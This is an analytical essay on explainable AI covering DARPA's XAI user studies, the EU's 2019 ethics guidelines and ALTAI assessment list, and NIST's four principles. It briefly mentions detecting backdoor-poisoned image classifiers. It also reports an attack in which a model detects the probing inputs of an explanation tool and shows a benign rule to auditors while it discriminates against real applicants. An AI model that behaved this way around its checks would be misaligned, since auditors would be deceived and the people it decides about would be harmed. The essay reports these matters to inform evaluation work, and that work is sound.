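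In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. The researchers assigned 33 of them by coin toss to use AAR/AI and the other 32 to work without it. Both groups watched the same game, saw the same tree and looked for flaws in the AI's reasoning.

The researchers had selected ten bugs, all based on errors the AI made naturally. In one, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two units of a certain type when the opponent could have produced only one. In another, it gave one move a more than 99% chance of winning and a very similar move a 0.1% chance.

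The AAR/AI participants had to answer questions about what the AI had done, why, and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the comparison group could move around the tree freely.

| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
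| Precision (share of reports that identified real bugs) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Participants earned credit for locating a bug and for describing it, with half marks for a partial description. The difference in recall is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in precision only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046).

Khanna and colleagues write that AAR/AI participants were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but this figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger than it is. If 40% of one group and 10% of another find a bug, the odds are 40 to 60 and 10 to 90. The odds ratio is therefore 6, but the first group is only four times as likely to find the bug. The AAR/AI participants' recall was about three times as high.

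Dodge and colleagues describe the full search tree as a sound and complete explanation of the agent's decisions. Participants saw only part of it, but that part contained every bug. The comparison group had this faithful information and knew this kind of game, but still found only 8% of the bugs. A government that only requires developers to supply a faithful explanation could get the same result, so it may also need to specify how people should work through one.

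Even with AAR/AI, users missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, and over 80% of their reports did not identify a real one. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were probably too short. They had also exaggerated some bugs because participants in pilot tests rarely noticed the natural versions, so people might find even fewer in practice. The AAR/AI group spent significantly more time on the task, which may explain part of its advantage. Both groups had explanations, so the experiment measures the value of the procedure and cannot show how people would have done without the tree.

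AAR/AI participants could also label the problems they found. Those who used labels based on AI concepts, the rules of the game or counting errors tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.45 to 0.54. Labelling may have helped them spot patterns, or the more capable participants may have chosen better labels.

### Explaining decisions about images

The Rutgers team treated explanation as a form of teaching. Its method, Bayesian teaching, uses a model of what a person already believes to choose examples that should bring that person's expectations closer to the AI's behaviour. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* reports that people who received no explanations projected their own beliefs onto an image classifier. If they recognised the object in a picture, they expected the classifier to recognise it too. They were therefore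 better at predicting its correct answers than its mistakes, and the gap was wider for familiar categories.

This suggests why explanations help more when the AI is wrong. People who assume that the system sees what they see will already predict its correct answers, so an explanation is most useful when that assumption fails. The choice of examples also mattered, and the method could predict which ones would improve people's predictions and which would cause problems.

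Rutgers also worked with GE Healthcare on scans for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Turek reports that radiologists in a user study could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. That is a success if the goal is to understand the system, but a doctor treating a patient must still work out whether the algorithm is right.

Raytheon BBN's team had less success with systems that answer questions about pictures. It tried saliency maps, English sentences and lists of feature names. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, the team's own account, reports "limited positive effects" from showing people fixed explanations alongside the system's answers, for example when teaching them to identify bird species. Many other teams were getting better results when users could interact with the explanations, so BBN moved towards interactive explanations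 too.

A study of the same type of system, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), found that existing explanations did not help people predict its answers or failures, but training people to become familiar with the system did.

Developers saw some of the clearest gains, although DARPA had designed the programme for end users. UC Berkeley adapted an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was using the same kind of visual evidence as in training, and to correct the classifier's answer if it was not. Turek reports that this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

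Turek also describes a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes when a particular trigger appears in an image. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detection systems working alone.

### Why people can like an explanation without performing better

Users can like an explanation as soon as they read it, but it improves their performance only if they could not already do the task well, the explanation changes what they should decide, and they have enough time and attention to use it. An explanation of a correct and obvious decision may please users without affecting the result. This would explain why Turek reported that users generally preferred explanations but performed better only under some conditions.

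People also judge an explanation by how well it fits their idea of a sensible reason. The StarCraft players who rejected correct explanations understood them but could not imagine a person failing in that way. People can also place more trust in a familiar explanation even when it leaves out something important. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a UCLA study, examined which explanations of a robot's behaviour led people to trust it. The robot had learned to open medicine bottles by observing humans. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, it worked best when it combined a symbolic component, which represented the sequence of actions, with a haptic one, which dealt with touch and force. But people trusted it most when they saw the symbolic explanation, which left out the forces the robot also relied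 on.

Self-reports can be inaccurate even about simple matters. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, participants who used AAR/AI spent significantly longer on their task than the comparison group but did not report significantly greater time pressure.

A framework that checks explanations by asking users whether they understood them can therefore approve an explanation that people find clear but cannot use, or reject a correct one because the system's real reasons seem strange. Prediction tasks and records of when people follow the system are better checks, if the test includes cases where the system is wrong. Asking about satisfaction is still useful, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike.

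### How far the results apply

Most of the evidence comes from people who faced no serious consequences for a bad decision outside the experiment. The StarCraft players and the gamers who looked for bugs, for example, were not responsible for a military operation. Khanna and colleagues describe such games as a proxy for dangerous situations that require strategy. Real operators might study an explanation more carefully because more depends on it, or less carefully because they are under pressure.

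About 85% of all participants worked unsupervised, so researchers had limited ability to tell how closely they were paying attention. The pandemic pushed some supervised studies online. *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans* (Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues) describes how differences in participants' equipment, internet connections and household distractions made it hard to keep conditions the same.

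The teams also measured different things. Charles River looked at game performance and mental models, Oregon State counted bugs and scored written descriptions, and Rutgers tested whether people could predict a classifier. UC Berkeley found that users trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could give it advice than when they only received explanations, though greater trust is not necessarily appropriate. Because there was no shared measure of success, nobody can combine the results for all 12,700 participants into an average benefit. The developers of several systems also ran the studies themselves, so they had an interest in a good result.

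The systems in DARPA's tests differed greatly from today's language models. They classified images, answered questions about pictures or played games, and many gave explanations as heat maps, bar charts and search trees. A language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. This provides the interaction that BBN's team wanted and may reduce the mental effort that hindered some of DARPA's participants. It may also make a false explanation more convincing, and DARPA's studies cannot show which effect is stronger. Researchers can still use the studies' basic design by comparing people's decisions with and without a language model's explanations and including cases where the model is wrong.

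### The toolkit and its use in defence testing

The programme's main software legacy is the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), an open-source collection of explanation methods. Kitware, a software company that took part in the programme from 2017, built the first version during a one-year follow-on project. *Xaitk-Saliency*, by Hu, Tunison and colleagues, describes the toolkit's package for generating saliency maps. The XAITK documentation prioritises black-box methods, which need no access to a model's internal workings, because people who test a system may not have that access. These methods typically alter or cover parts of an image and record how the model's output changes.

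The toolkit later became part of the US Defense Department's testing work. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue developing XAITK and a separate toolkit for testing robustness. The money came from the second phase of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme run by the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the programme aims to make testing software broadly available across the department and change how the department evaluates AI.

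This work draws more on DARPA's techniques for producing explanations than on its methods for testing them on people. A saliency map can show a tester which part of an image affected a model, but the tester may still misread the map or make no better decision after seeing it. In Oregon State's experiment with the tank, saliency maps alone did not significantly improve people's descriptions of the AI. The results with poisoned classifiers suggest that professional testers may get more from the maps than those participants did, but confirming this would require a separate user study.

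The programme's psychologists kept working on evaluation. Clancey's list of publications in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* includes a 2023 paper on the minimum rigour needed when testing how people work with AI. At a later Dagstuhl seminar, a meeting of computer scientists in Germany, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow said that the field still lacked consistent human-centred measures and that many studies of explainable AI had no human participants.

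## The EU ethics guidelines of 2019 and their assessment list

The European Union's ethics guidelines start from the rights of the people a system affects, whereas DARPA wanted explanations that help the person operating it. Under the guidelines, a refused loan applicant therefore matters as much as the loan officer.

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, explains the reasons in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Governments and private bodies were publishing ethical principles for AI, and an organisation trading across the single market could not tell which ones to follow. The Commission asked the experts for one European framework that developers could put into practice.

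The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The group was independent, and its text includes a notice that the views in it are not an official position of the European Commission. The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), issued the same day, describes the guidelines as non-binding and says they create no new legal obligations. In that document, however, the Commission supported the guidelines' seven main requirements and encouraged organisations to apply them. The EU's AI Act later drew on those requirements.

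### Where "explicability" came from

The guidelines use an unusual word, "explicability", which the expert group took from AI4People, a European project on AI ethics. The philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired the project's scientific committee and also sat on the expert group.

In 2018 AI4People compared six existing sets of AI principles, including one from a committee of the UK House of Lords. Most of the principles fitted under four headings used in medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. AI4People added explicability as a fifth because the other four depend on it. People can't tell whether a system does good or harm without some understanding of what it does. They can't sensibly decide whether to let a machine make a choice unless they know how it would choose, and they can't hold anyone responsible for a bad outcome unless they can find out how it came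 about.

AI4People divided the principle of explicability into intelligibility, which concerns how a system works, and accountability, which concerns who is responsible for the way it works. Explicability is therefore broader than explainability. For example, a bank that names the manager responsible for its credit-scoring model has met part of the principle, even if it does not explain why it refuses applications.

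### From the December draft to the April text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, adopted all five AI4People principles. Its explicability principle, headed "Operate transparently", called for systems that people with different levels of expertise could audit and understand. The draft also stated that individuals and groups could request evidence of the "baseline parameters and instructions" behind an AI decision. An applicant refused by the invented bank could have read this as permission to ask for the points table.

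More than 500 contributors commented on the draft during a six-week consultation, and Smuha reports that some of their comments were impossible to reconcile. Some contributors found the draft too negative about AI and others too optimistic. They also disagreed about whether to discuss artificial general intelligence, as did the group's own members.

The April text has four principles, since "do good" is no longer one of them. The group merged four pairs of the draft's ten requirements, such as robustness with safety and privacy with data governance, and added one on the well-being of society and the environment, which left seven. It also made compliance with the law a separate component of trustworthy AI.

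In April the group kept explicability as a principle but added qualifications that were not in the December wording. The draft's summary of its guidance had applied the phrase "to the extent possible" to tracing decisions back to their inputs, whereas the April version applied it to explaining decisions. The principle no longer included the sentence about requesting evidence, although a related demand appears later in the document.

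### What the principle requires

The final principle requires that processes be transparent, that organisations openly communicate the capabilities and purpose of their systems, and that decisions be, "to the extent possible", explainable to "those directly and indirectly affected". The qualifier applies only to explaining decisions, and the OECD qualified its own principle in much the same place a month later. The group's reason for all three requirements was that nobody can properly challenge a decision without such information.

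The guidelines acknowledge that it is "not always possible" to explain why a model produced a particular output and which combination of inputs contributed to it. They call such models black boxes and say they need special attention. In those cases "other explicability measures" may be required, such as traceability, auditability and transparent communication about what the system can do. The system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights.

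These substitutes mostly help auditors and engineers, whereas the group had justified the principle by the affected person's need to contest a decision. Suppose the bank replaces its points table with a model that nobody can interpret. Good traceability lets the bank establish which version of the model refused an applicant and which data it used. Auditability lets an outside examiner test whether the model treats groups differently. If the bank communicates honestly, the applicant may learn that 8% of its refusals are mistaken. The applicant still does not know why the model refused the loan or whether this refusal is among the 8%. A trace could expose a wrong figure in the file, but only if somebody shows it to the applicant.

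The wording also leaves open who decides what is possible. "Possible" might mean possible for the model a bank already has, or for any model that would perform nearly as well. On the first reading, a bank can choose an opaque model, which makes explanation impossible, and then rely on the concession. On the second, Rudin's evidence about short rule lists would often remove that excuse for tabular data. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals narrow it further, since they can give an applicant something to act on without explaining the model's internal logic.

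According to the guidelines, how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A footnote contrasts inaccurate shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with systems that assess whether a convicted person should get parole. The Commission made the same point by comparing an unsuitable book recommendation with a misdiagnosed cancer.

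This sliding scale is sensible, but it considers only how serious the consequences of an error would be. A prisoner whom a system correctly assesses as dangerous, or an applicant whom a bank correctly refuses, still has reason to want an explanation, because they may learn from it what would have to change before the next hearing or application. The text also sets no level of severity above which an organisation may not use a model it can't explain. Even in a parole case, where the need for explicability is highest, the substitutes remain available.

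### Explainability as part of transparency

The second level of the document turns the principles into seven requirements. The fourth, transparency, has three parts: traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the data, the algorithms and the system's decisions. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its abilities and limits are.

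The group defined explainability as the ability to explain both a system's technical processes and "the related human decisions", such as where an organisation chose to use it. Beyond how an output came about, an organisation should be able to explain how far the system shapes its decisions, why it designed the system as it did, and why it uses the system. On the technical side, the guidelines require that people can understand and trace the system's decisions. Understanding corresponds to comprehensibility and tracing is closer to faithfulness, although a record of a model's inputs and outputs does not show how the model combined the inputs.

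The firmest sentence on explainability appears in this part of the text. Whenever a system has a significant impact on people's lives, it should be possible to demand "a suitable explanation" of its decision-making process. The explanation should be timely and adapted to its reader, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The sentence omits the qualifier "to the extent possible", which puts it in some tension with the principle it is supposed to carry out. The Commission adopted the weaker wording in its summary of the transparency requirement, which calls for explainability "to the extent possible" and leaves out the right to demand an explanation.

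The guidelines also accept that improving explainability "may reduce" accuracy, and that improving accuracy may reduce explainability. DARPA had made a similar assumption, and Rudin's objections to it apply here as well. But the European group did at least set conditions for the trade-off. Under accountability, it asked organisations to justify and document any trade-off between requirements, and not to go ahead with the system in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. A lender that gave up explainability for accuracy would therefore need to record how much accuracy it gained, which is close to the report Rudin wanted governments to demand.

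The group offered little guidance on methods. In a short passage on "explanation methods", it describes explainable AI as a field of research and acknowledges that explaining neural networks is still an open challenge. It notes that a tiny change to an image can make a network confuse a school bus with an ostrich. The passage contains no recommended technique and no way to check whether an explanation is correct. DARPA's programme was then halfway through and had not yet published its main findings on users.

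### The questions in the pilot list and in ALTAI

The third level is a list of questions that organisations ask themselves. Smuha writes that the experts wanted to go beyond principles so that signing up to voluntary guidelines would not become "an empty PR-exercise".

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records that the first version of the list was piloted from 26 June to 1 December 2019 through an open survey, in-depth interviews with selected organisations, and an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), which announced the revised list on 17 July 2020. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reports that participants wanted improvements in feasibility, content, structure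 and the list's relation to existing rules. The group responded with a shorter list, less overlap between questions and fewer adjectives that readers could interpret in different ways.

ALTAI removed more on explainability than it added, replacing the pilot list's three main questions and the seven points beneath them with two questions. The table paraphrases both questions and gives each an answer that would let a lender with an opaque model tick the box.

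| Pilot list, 2019 | ALTAI, 2020 | A lender's grounds for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Did you assess how far people can understand the system's decisions? | Dropped | Staff rated a sample of refusal letters |
| Did you assess how far its decisions influence the organisation's own? | Dropped | A memo records that the model decides all small loans |
| Did you assess why you use this system in this area? | Dropped | The memo cites speed |
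| Did you assess its business model? | Dropped | The memo cites fewer defaults |
| Did you ensure an explanation of each outcome that all users can understand? | Reworded: did you explain the decisions to the users? | Every letter gives two reasons in plain language |
| Did you design for interpretability from the start? | Dropped | The project plan included explanation software |
| Did you try to use the simplest, most interpretable model possible? | Dropped | The bank tried a points table, then chose a more accurate model |
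| Did you assess whether you can analyse and update the data? | Dropped here, though traceability questions cover data | Analysts can search the records |
| Did you assess whether you can examine the model after training? | Dropped | Engineers have access to it |
| No equivalent | New: do you continuously survey users on whether they understand the decisions? | A monthly questionnaire goes out |

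None of these answers requires the bank to compare the reasons in its letters with what the model did. Suppose a post-hoc method writes the reasons for 1,000 refusals, and 700 letters name the factor that mattered most while 300 name a wrong one. Readers can't tell which letters are wrong, so 90% of each group report that they understood, which gives a survey total of 630 + 270 = 900. The total would also be 900 if every letter were correct. The bank could run a rough check by changing the named factor in some files and seeing whether the score moves much, but neither list requires this.

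The new question is still an improvement in one respect, because it prompts the organisation to survey its users repeatedly. The question in the pilot list was whether all users could understand the explanation, which an organisation could answer without consulting them. But a survey records what people believe they have understood, and in DARPA's studies that belief was a poor guide to what people could do with an explanation.

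The most serious loss is probably the question about the simplest model. Only this question tested the claim that explanation is "not always possible", because it required developers to look for a readable alternative before settling on an opaque model. "Simplest" may have been one of the adjectives that pilot users found hard to interpret. ALTAI removed the question but kept the concession about black boxes in its introduction to the explainability questions.

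ALTAI also narrowed the audience for explanations. The principle concerns everyone a decision affects, while both of ALTAI's explainability questions concern "users". Its glossary distinguishes the end-user, who works with the system, from the subject, whom the system affects. A bank could truthfully answer yes to both questions if it explained its model's scores to its loan officers, who are the users, and surveyed them every month, even if it told loan applicants, who are the subjects, nothing.

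Other parts of ALTAI make up for some of this loss. The communication questions cover whether users learn the purpose, criteria and limitations of a system's decisions, and the traceability questions cover whether the organisation can trace which data and which model or rules led to an output. Both help an investigator establish what happened, but neither covers whether the explanation agrees with the trace.

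### What organisations did with ALTAI

The group released ALTAI as a document and as an online tool. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on hospital AI, counts 63 questions in it. At the end of each section, the organisation rates itself from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The tool then charts the seven ratings and generates recommendations based on particular answers. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, the results are confidential and based on the organisation's own assessment, and the experts do not guarantee that a system assessed with the tool meets the requirements.

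Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, applied the assessment list to three health projects for older people, on neurodegenerative disease, physical rehabilitation at home and the exchange of health data across borders. Of the seven requirements, transparency received the best overall rating. Yet the tool advised two of the projects to survey users about whether they understood the system's decisions, and advised the rehabilitation project to explain those decisions to users. Ratings and recommendations can differ because the team chooses the rating itself, regardless of its answers to the tool's questions. One person answered for each project, so the results are weak evidence about health AI in general, but they show that a team can rate its transparency favourably without having explained the system's decisions to users.

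*Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes the opposite mismatch in a factory setting. The paper gives its system lower ratings for human oversight and societal well-being, but the tool produced no recommendations for either.

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applies ALTAI to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that an imagined supplier would sell to a car manufacturer. SMIRK uses radar to detect a possible collision, then passes a camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues considered the explainability questions relevant. A driver can't take in explanations from several assistance systems at once, but the system must be able to provide them on request, and courts, insurers and government agencies may request them.

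Their answers show how little a company must do to answer the questions. Company X answers the question about explaining decisions by saying that it logs every decision with the camera and radar data behind it, and will explain a particular decision whenever the manufacturer asks. It answers the question about surveying users' understanding by saying that the manufacturer will run standard customer satisfaction surveys that include the braking system. The engineers and researchers who wrote these answers were honestly trying to comply. An engineer can use a log to reproduce the network's output, but still has to work out why the network detected a pedestrian where there was none. A driver may also be satisfied with a car without understanding its braking decisions.

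*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes software that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. The developers used ALTAI to decide what to improve. Human agency and oversight received the lowest rating, 3.66, so they added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy. They judged that transparency needed no changes.

Several researchers trace such results to the form of the questions. *E-LENS* (2025), which proposes a different method of ethics assurance, objects that most of ALTAI's questions can be answered with a yes or no and lead to no detailed advice. The hospital paper reaches a similar view and argues that designers need to justify their choices, with help from specialists in several fields. An organisation can make its answers less dependent on one person's optimism by having several people complete the list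 separately. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud did this for a product recommender, with three researchers and the company that provided the case.

Rajamäki and colleagues report that the health teams found the tool reliable and easy to use, and Borg and colleagues found most of it applicable to cars. It seems to get project teams to discuss explanations, but it gives outsiders almost no evidence about whether the explanations are any good.

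### Robbins: explain decisions, not machines

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins argued against the principle itself, criticising AI4People and the December draft among others. Robbins argued that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether AI made it. A refused loan, for example, requires reasons whether the decision came from a person, a points table or a neural network. Requiring explanations from AI as such would also burden its many harmless uses for which nobody needs one.

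The April text largely addresses this point. Its duty to explain is stronger when the consequences are more serious, with examples ranging from shopping recommendations to parole decisions. The duty still applies only to AI, but that is because the guidelines are about AI, and it does not imply that human officials owe no reasons for their decisions.

Robbins's "catch" is harder to answer. An explanation of a refusal is useful only if its reader can tell whether the reasons are acceptable, which requires already knowing which considerations should count. But people who know that can write those considerations into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning. AI is therefore either unsuitable or redundant for any decision that requires explanation.

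The example of the invented bank suggests where this goes too far. Its managers may know that missed payments are a fair consideration and that religion is not, without knowing whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 15 points or 5. They can learn the number from past loans. People can also recognise a bad reason they would never have thought to list. No hospital would have written down in advance that a model must not treat asthma as protection against pneumonia, but a doctor who saw that rule would object at once. So an explanation can be useful even when people don't know all the right considerations.

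Part of the argument still holds despite these replies. If the considerations are known and only their weights are missing, a readable model can learn the weights, so the bank doesn't need an opaque one. When nobody can say what would count as a good reason, as with patterns of pixels in a scan, the reader of an explanation has much less to judge. It may then be better to test how often the system is right.

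### Metzinger and "ethics washing"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, published an article in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day the guidelines appeared. He called the process "ethics washing", meaning that industry cultivates ethical debate to delay effective regulation. He wrote that industry dominated the group and that, by his count, only four of its 52 members were ethicists. He called the text lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague, and said it used rhetoric to cover up difficult problems, including explainability.

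Metzinger had helped to draw up a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. It included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI systems that people can no longer understand or control. Other members objected to the term, and both the draft and the final text use only "critical concerns". These include autonomous weapons and citizen scoring, but not AI that nobody can understand. The omission is the clearest case in which the group considered a firm rule on explainability and chose a flexible one, since the principle of explicability allows substitutes for an explanation when a system cannot be understood.

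There are good replies to the broader charge. Smuha points out that members came from many backgrounds, including workers' and consumers' organisations, and that the group was also tasked with advising the EU and its member states on policy and regulation. It delivered that advice in June 2019. The December draft had already stated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or discourage regulation, and binding legislation did follow. Metzinger himself considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject and supported carrying them forward.

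Organisations complete the ALTAI assessment list themselves and can keep the results private. If a company advertises its transparency on that basis, outsiders cannot check the claim. The group's disclaimer shows that it did not intend the tool as a certificate, but a company can still cite a high rating in its publicity. On explainability, Metzinger's complaint about vagueness is therefore better supported than his complaint about motive.

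### Should general guidelines leave the criteria to each sector?

The guidelines' vagueness is defensible because they cover every use of AI, from song recommendations to medical treatment, and no single standard for a good explanation could suit all of them. A radiologist, a driver and a loan applicant need different explanations at different speeds. The December draft states that each context needs a tailored approach, and ALTAI invites organisations to add or remove questions to suit their sector.

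Borg and colleagues agreed from experience. They recommended that task forces of ethicists and engineers write versions of ALTAI for particular industries, and cited how a general standard for functional safety had branched into specialised ones for cars and other fields. The group itself cannot write them because, according to *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of the tool, it has disbanded.

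Others have begun to fill the gap. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* lists evidence that a health organisation could produce for ALTAI's transparency requirement, including logs of data and models and an explanation for each case. Maathuis, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote *Checklist for evaluating the meaningfulness of AI system explanations for internal users* for staff such as insurance claims assessors, who have to understand a system's decision and then explain it to a customer. Writing six years after the guidelines, they observe that organisations widely accept the need for explanation but often remain unclear about how to provide it.

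The defence justifies leaving out thresholds, but it does not justify leaving out the question of whether anyone has tested the explanations. ALTAI already asks organisations to measure and monitor their systems' accuracy without setting an acceptable error rate. It also asks them to choose a definition of fairness and set up quantitative measures for it, although experts disagree about such definitions at least as much as they do about explanations. A similar question, such as "How did you test whether your explanations match what the system did?", would apply to a hospital, a carmaker and a bank, and each could answer it by its own standard.

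## NIST's four principles of explainable AI

The EU's assessment list has no question about how an organisation checked its explanations against what its system did. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, looked like the right body to fill that gap because its main work is developing measurement methods and technical standards. It does not regulate AI, so its guidance is not binding.

NIST took up explainability as part of wider work on trust in AI. Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020) traces that work to an executive order of February 2019, which directed NIST to plan for technical standards that reflect public trust and confidence in AI. According to NIST's *AI Research* (2020), its researchers also wanted to write a "metrologist's guide" to AI (metrology is the science of measurement). NIST published draft principles in August 2020, took comments until 15 October and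 held an online workshop the following January. The final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), came out in September 2021. It presents the principles as a roadmap for future measurement, so NIST was still preparing to develop tests.

### Evidence or reasons of any quality

Under the explanation principle, a system "delivers or contains accompanying evidence or reason(s)" for its outputs, its processes or both. An output is what the system produces or does, such as a refused loan or a steering movement. The process is the design and workflow behind the system, including documentation and information about the data its developers used.

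Phillips and colleagues state that the explanation principle is independent of whether an explanation is correct, informative or intelligible. The invented bank would satisfy it by telling the refused applicant "income too low", although its rule ignores income. A document about the model's training data that never mentions the applicant's case would also satisfy it. This makes some sense, because an auditor can first check whether a system offers any explanation at all and then judge the explanation. But customers learn almost nothing about how good a company's explanations are from its claim to follow the principle.

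### When understanding and accuracy pull apart

The meaningful principle requires explanations that are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)". What people find meaningful varies between audiences and can change as a person gains experience with a system. Phillips and colleagues cite research suggesting that people more easily understand why a system did something than why it did not do something else. DARPA had wanted its systems to explain both.

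The third principle, explanation accuracy, is NIST's version of faithfulness. The explanation must correctly reflect the reason for the output, the system's process, or both. Explanation accuracy differs from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. Suppose a clerk typed three missed payments when the applicant had missed only one. The refusal is wrong, since the correct score is 50. The explanation "your missed payments counted most against you" is still accurate, and it is the explanation most likely to expose the clerk's mistake.

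Under this wording, an accurate account of the process is enough by itself. A bank could therefore truthfully describe how it trained its model without giving the applicant a true reason for the refusal.

Phillips and colleagues accept that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict. For example, a neuroscientist explains a finding to a colleague in technical detail but gives students a simpler version that is easier for them to understand but leaves more out. The US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" gives no reason for the warning. Phillips and colleagues write that such a brief explanation would not count as highly accurate by some measures, although its brevity helps people act quickly.

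This treats omissions and errors as the same kind of fault. The tornado alert is incomplete but true. If a tester scored the bank's letters by how many of the three factors they mention, a letter that correctly names missed payments as the main reason would score one out of three, while one that lists all three factors but wrongly puts savings first would score three. Explanations may need to be short so that people can understand them, but they don't need to be false, so a framework could require truth while letting the amount of detail vary.

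### Knowledge limits

Under the knowledge limits principle, a system should work only in the conditions its developers intended and answer only when it has "sufficient confidence in its output". Phillips and colleagues give the example of software that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the software should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the software should report that instead of guessing the species.

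Both replies include a reason, but the principle mainly concerns whether a system should answer at all. An opaque neural network could comply by declining to answer whenever its confidence fell below 80%, even if nobody knew how it recognised birds. The bank's points table, which anyone can read, would break the principle if a clerk used it to score a company, because the bank designed it for individuals. The knowledge limits principle therefore has as much to do with reliability as with explanation. It does help answer DARPA's question "When can I trust you?", which an accurate explanation of a single output may not answer.

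The principle also depends on a system's estimate of its own confidence, which can be wrong. If a bird classifier labels an apple as a robin with 95% confidence, the result will pass the system's confidence threshold. Writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, Haga and Vickers (2020) commented on the draft. They asked whether an explanation should state the uncertainty of an output and warn users about inputs unlike the training data. They also asked for research to support the division into two kinds of limit. The final text includes the division but cites no research to support it.

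### Purposes, styles and risks

Phillips and colleagues classify explanations by purpose, meaning why someone wants one, and by style, meaning how the system delivers it. Style has three elements:

- The level of detail runs from a one-line alert to a full technical report.
- The format may be a graphic, speech or writing, or an alarm that catches the attention of someone who wasn't expecting an explanation.
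- The degree of interaction may be declarative, one-way or two-way.

A declarative explanation answers one fixed question, such as when a bank sends reasons with every refusal. In a one-way interaction, the person chooses the question, for instance by entering a higher savings figure to see the new score. In a two-way interaction, the system can also ask the person questions. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no system could do this. Chatbots now can, but their explanations may be inaccurate even when the conversation is fluent.

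Explanations also carry risks. Readers may ignore one they don't understand, and an inaccurate one could lead a face examiner to the wrong identification or a court to an injustice. Several explanations together may reveal a company's trade secrets, and Phillips and colleagues ask how many it would take for a user to understand the system. The invented bank's rule contains four unknown numbers, the 40 starting points and the three weights, so four letters that state each applicant's details and score would usually be enough to work them out. Each letter would reveal far less about a large neural network.

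### How to measure each principle

Phillips and colleagues review measurement methods principle by principle but do not choose among them or set a minimum score for passing. For the explanation principle, they only survey the available techniques, because a system satisfies it by giving any evidence or reason.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is meaningful by using prediction tasks and rating scales like those in DARPA's programme, or by timing people on a task and counting their correct decisions. Some instead measure the size or complexity of the model. This is risky, because in one experiment the report cites, people could simulate a model better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing more overloaded them.

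Researchers can test an explanation's accuracy by checking how often a post-hoc model gives the same outputs as the original. They can also change or delete the inputs that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Phillips and colleagues call such metrics a work in progress and warn that matching outputs are not enough. They describe an attack on explanation tools that work by sending a model slightly altered inputs. A dishonest bank could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule when it detects the altered inputs, so that the tool describes the harmless rule.

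The report gives no methods for measuring knowledge limits, because its authors knew of only limited work on the subject, but this principle may be the easiest of the four to measure. A tester could show the bird software 100 pictures of apples and count how often it declined to name a species. The tester would also have to count how often it declined to answer when shown clear pictures of birds, since software that never answered would otherwise pass. The tester could also collect 1,000 answers that the software gave with 90% confidence. About 900 should be right, and if only 700 are, the software is overconfident.

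When NIST announced the draft, P. Jonathon Phillips, the report's lead author, said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability." NIST has since stopped updating the project's web page, which still describes the metrologist's guide as planned.

### Do people meet the same principles?

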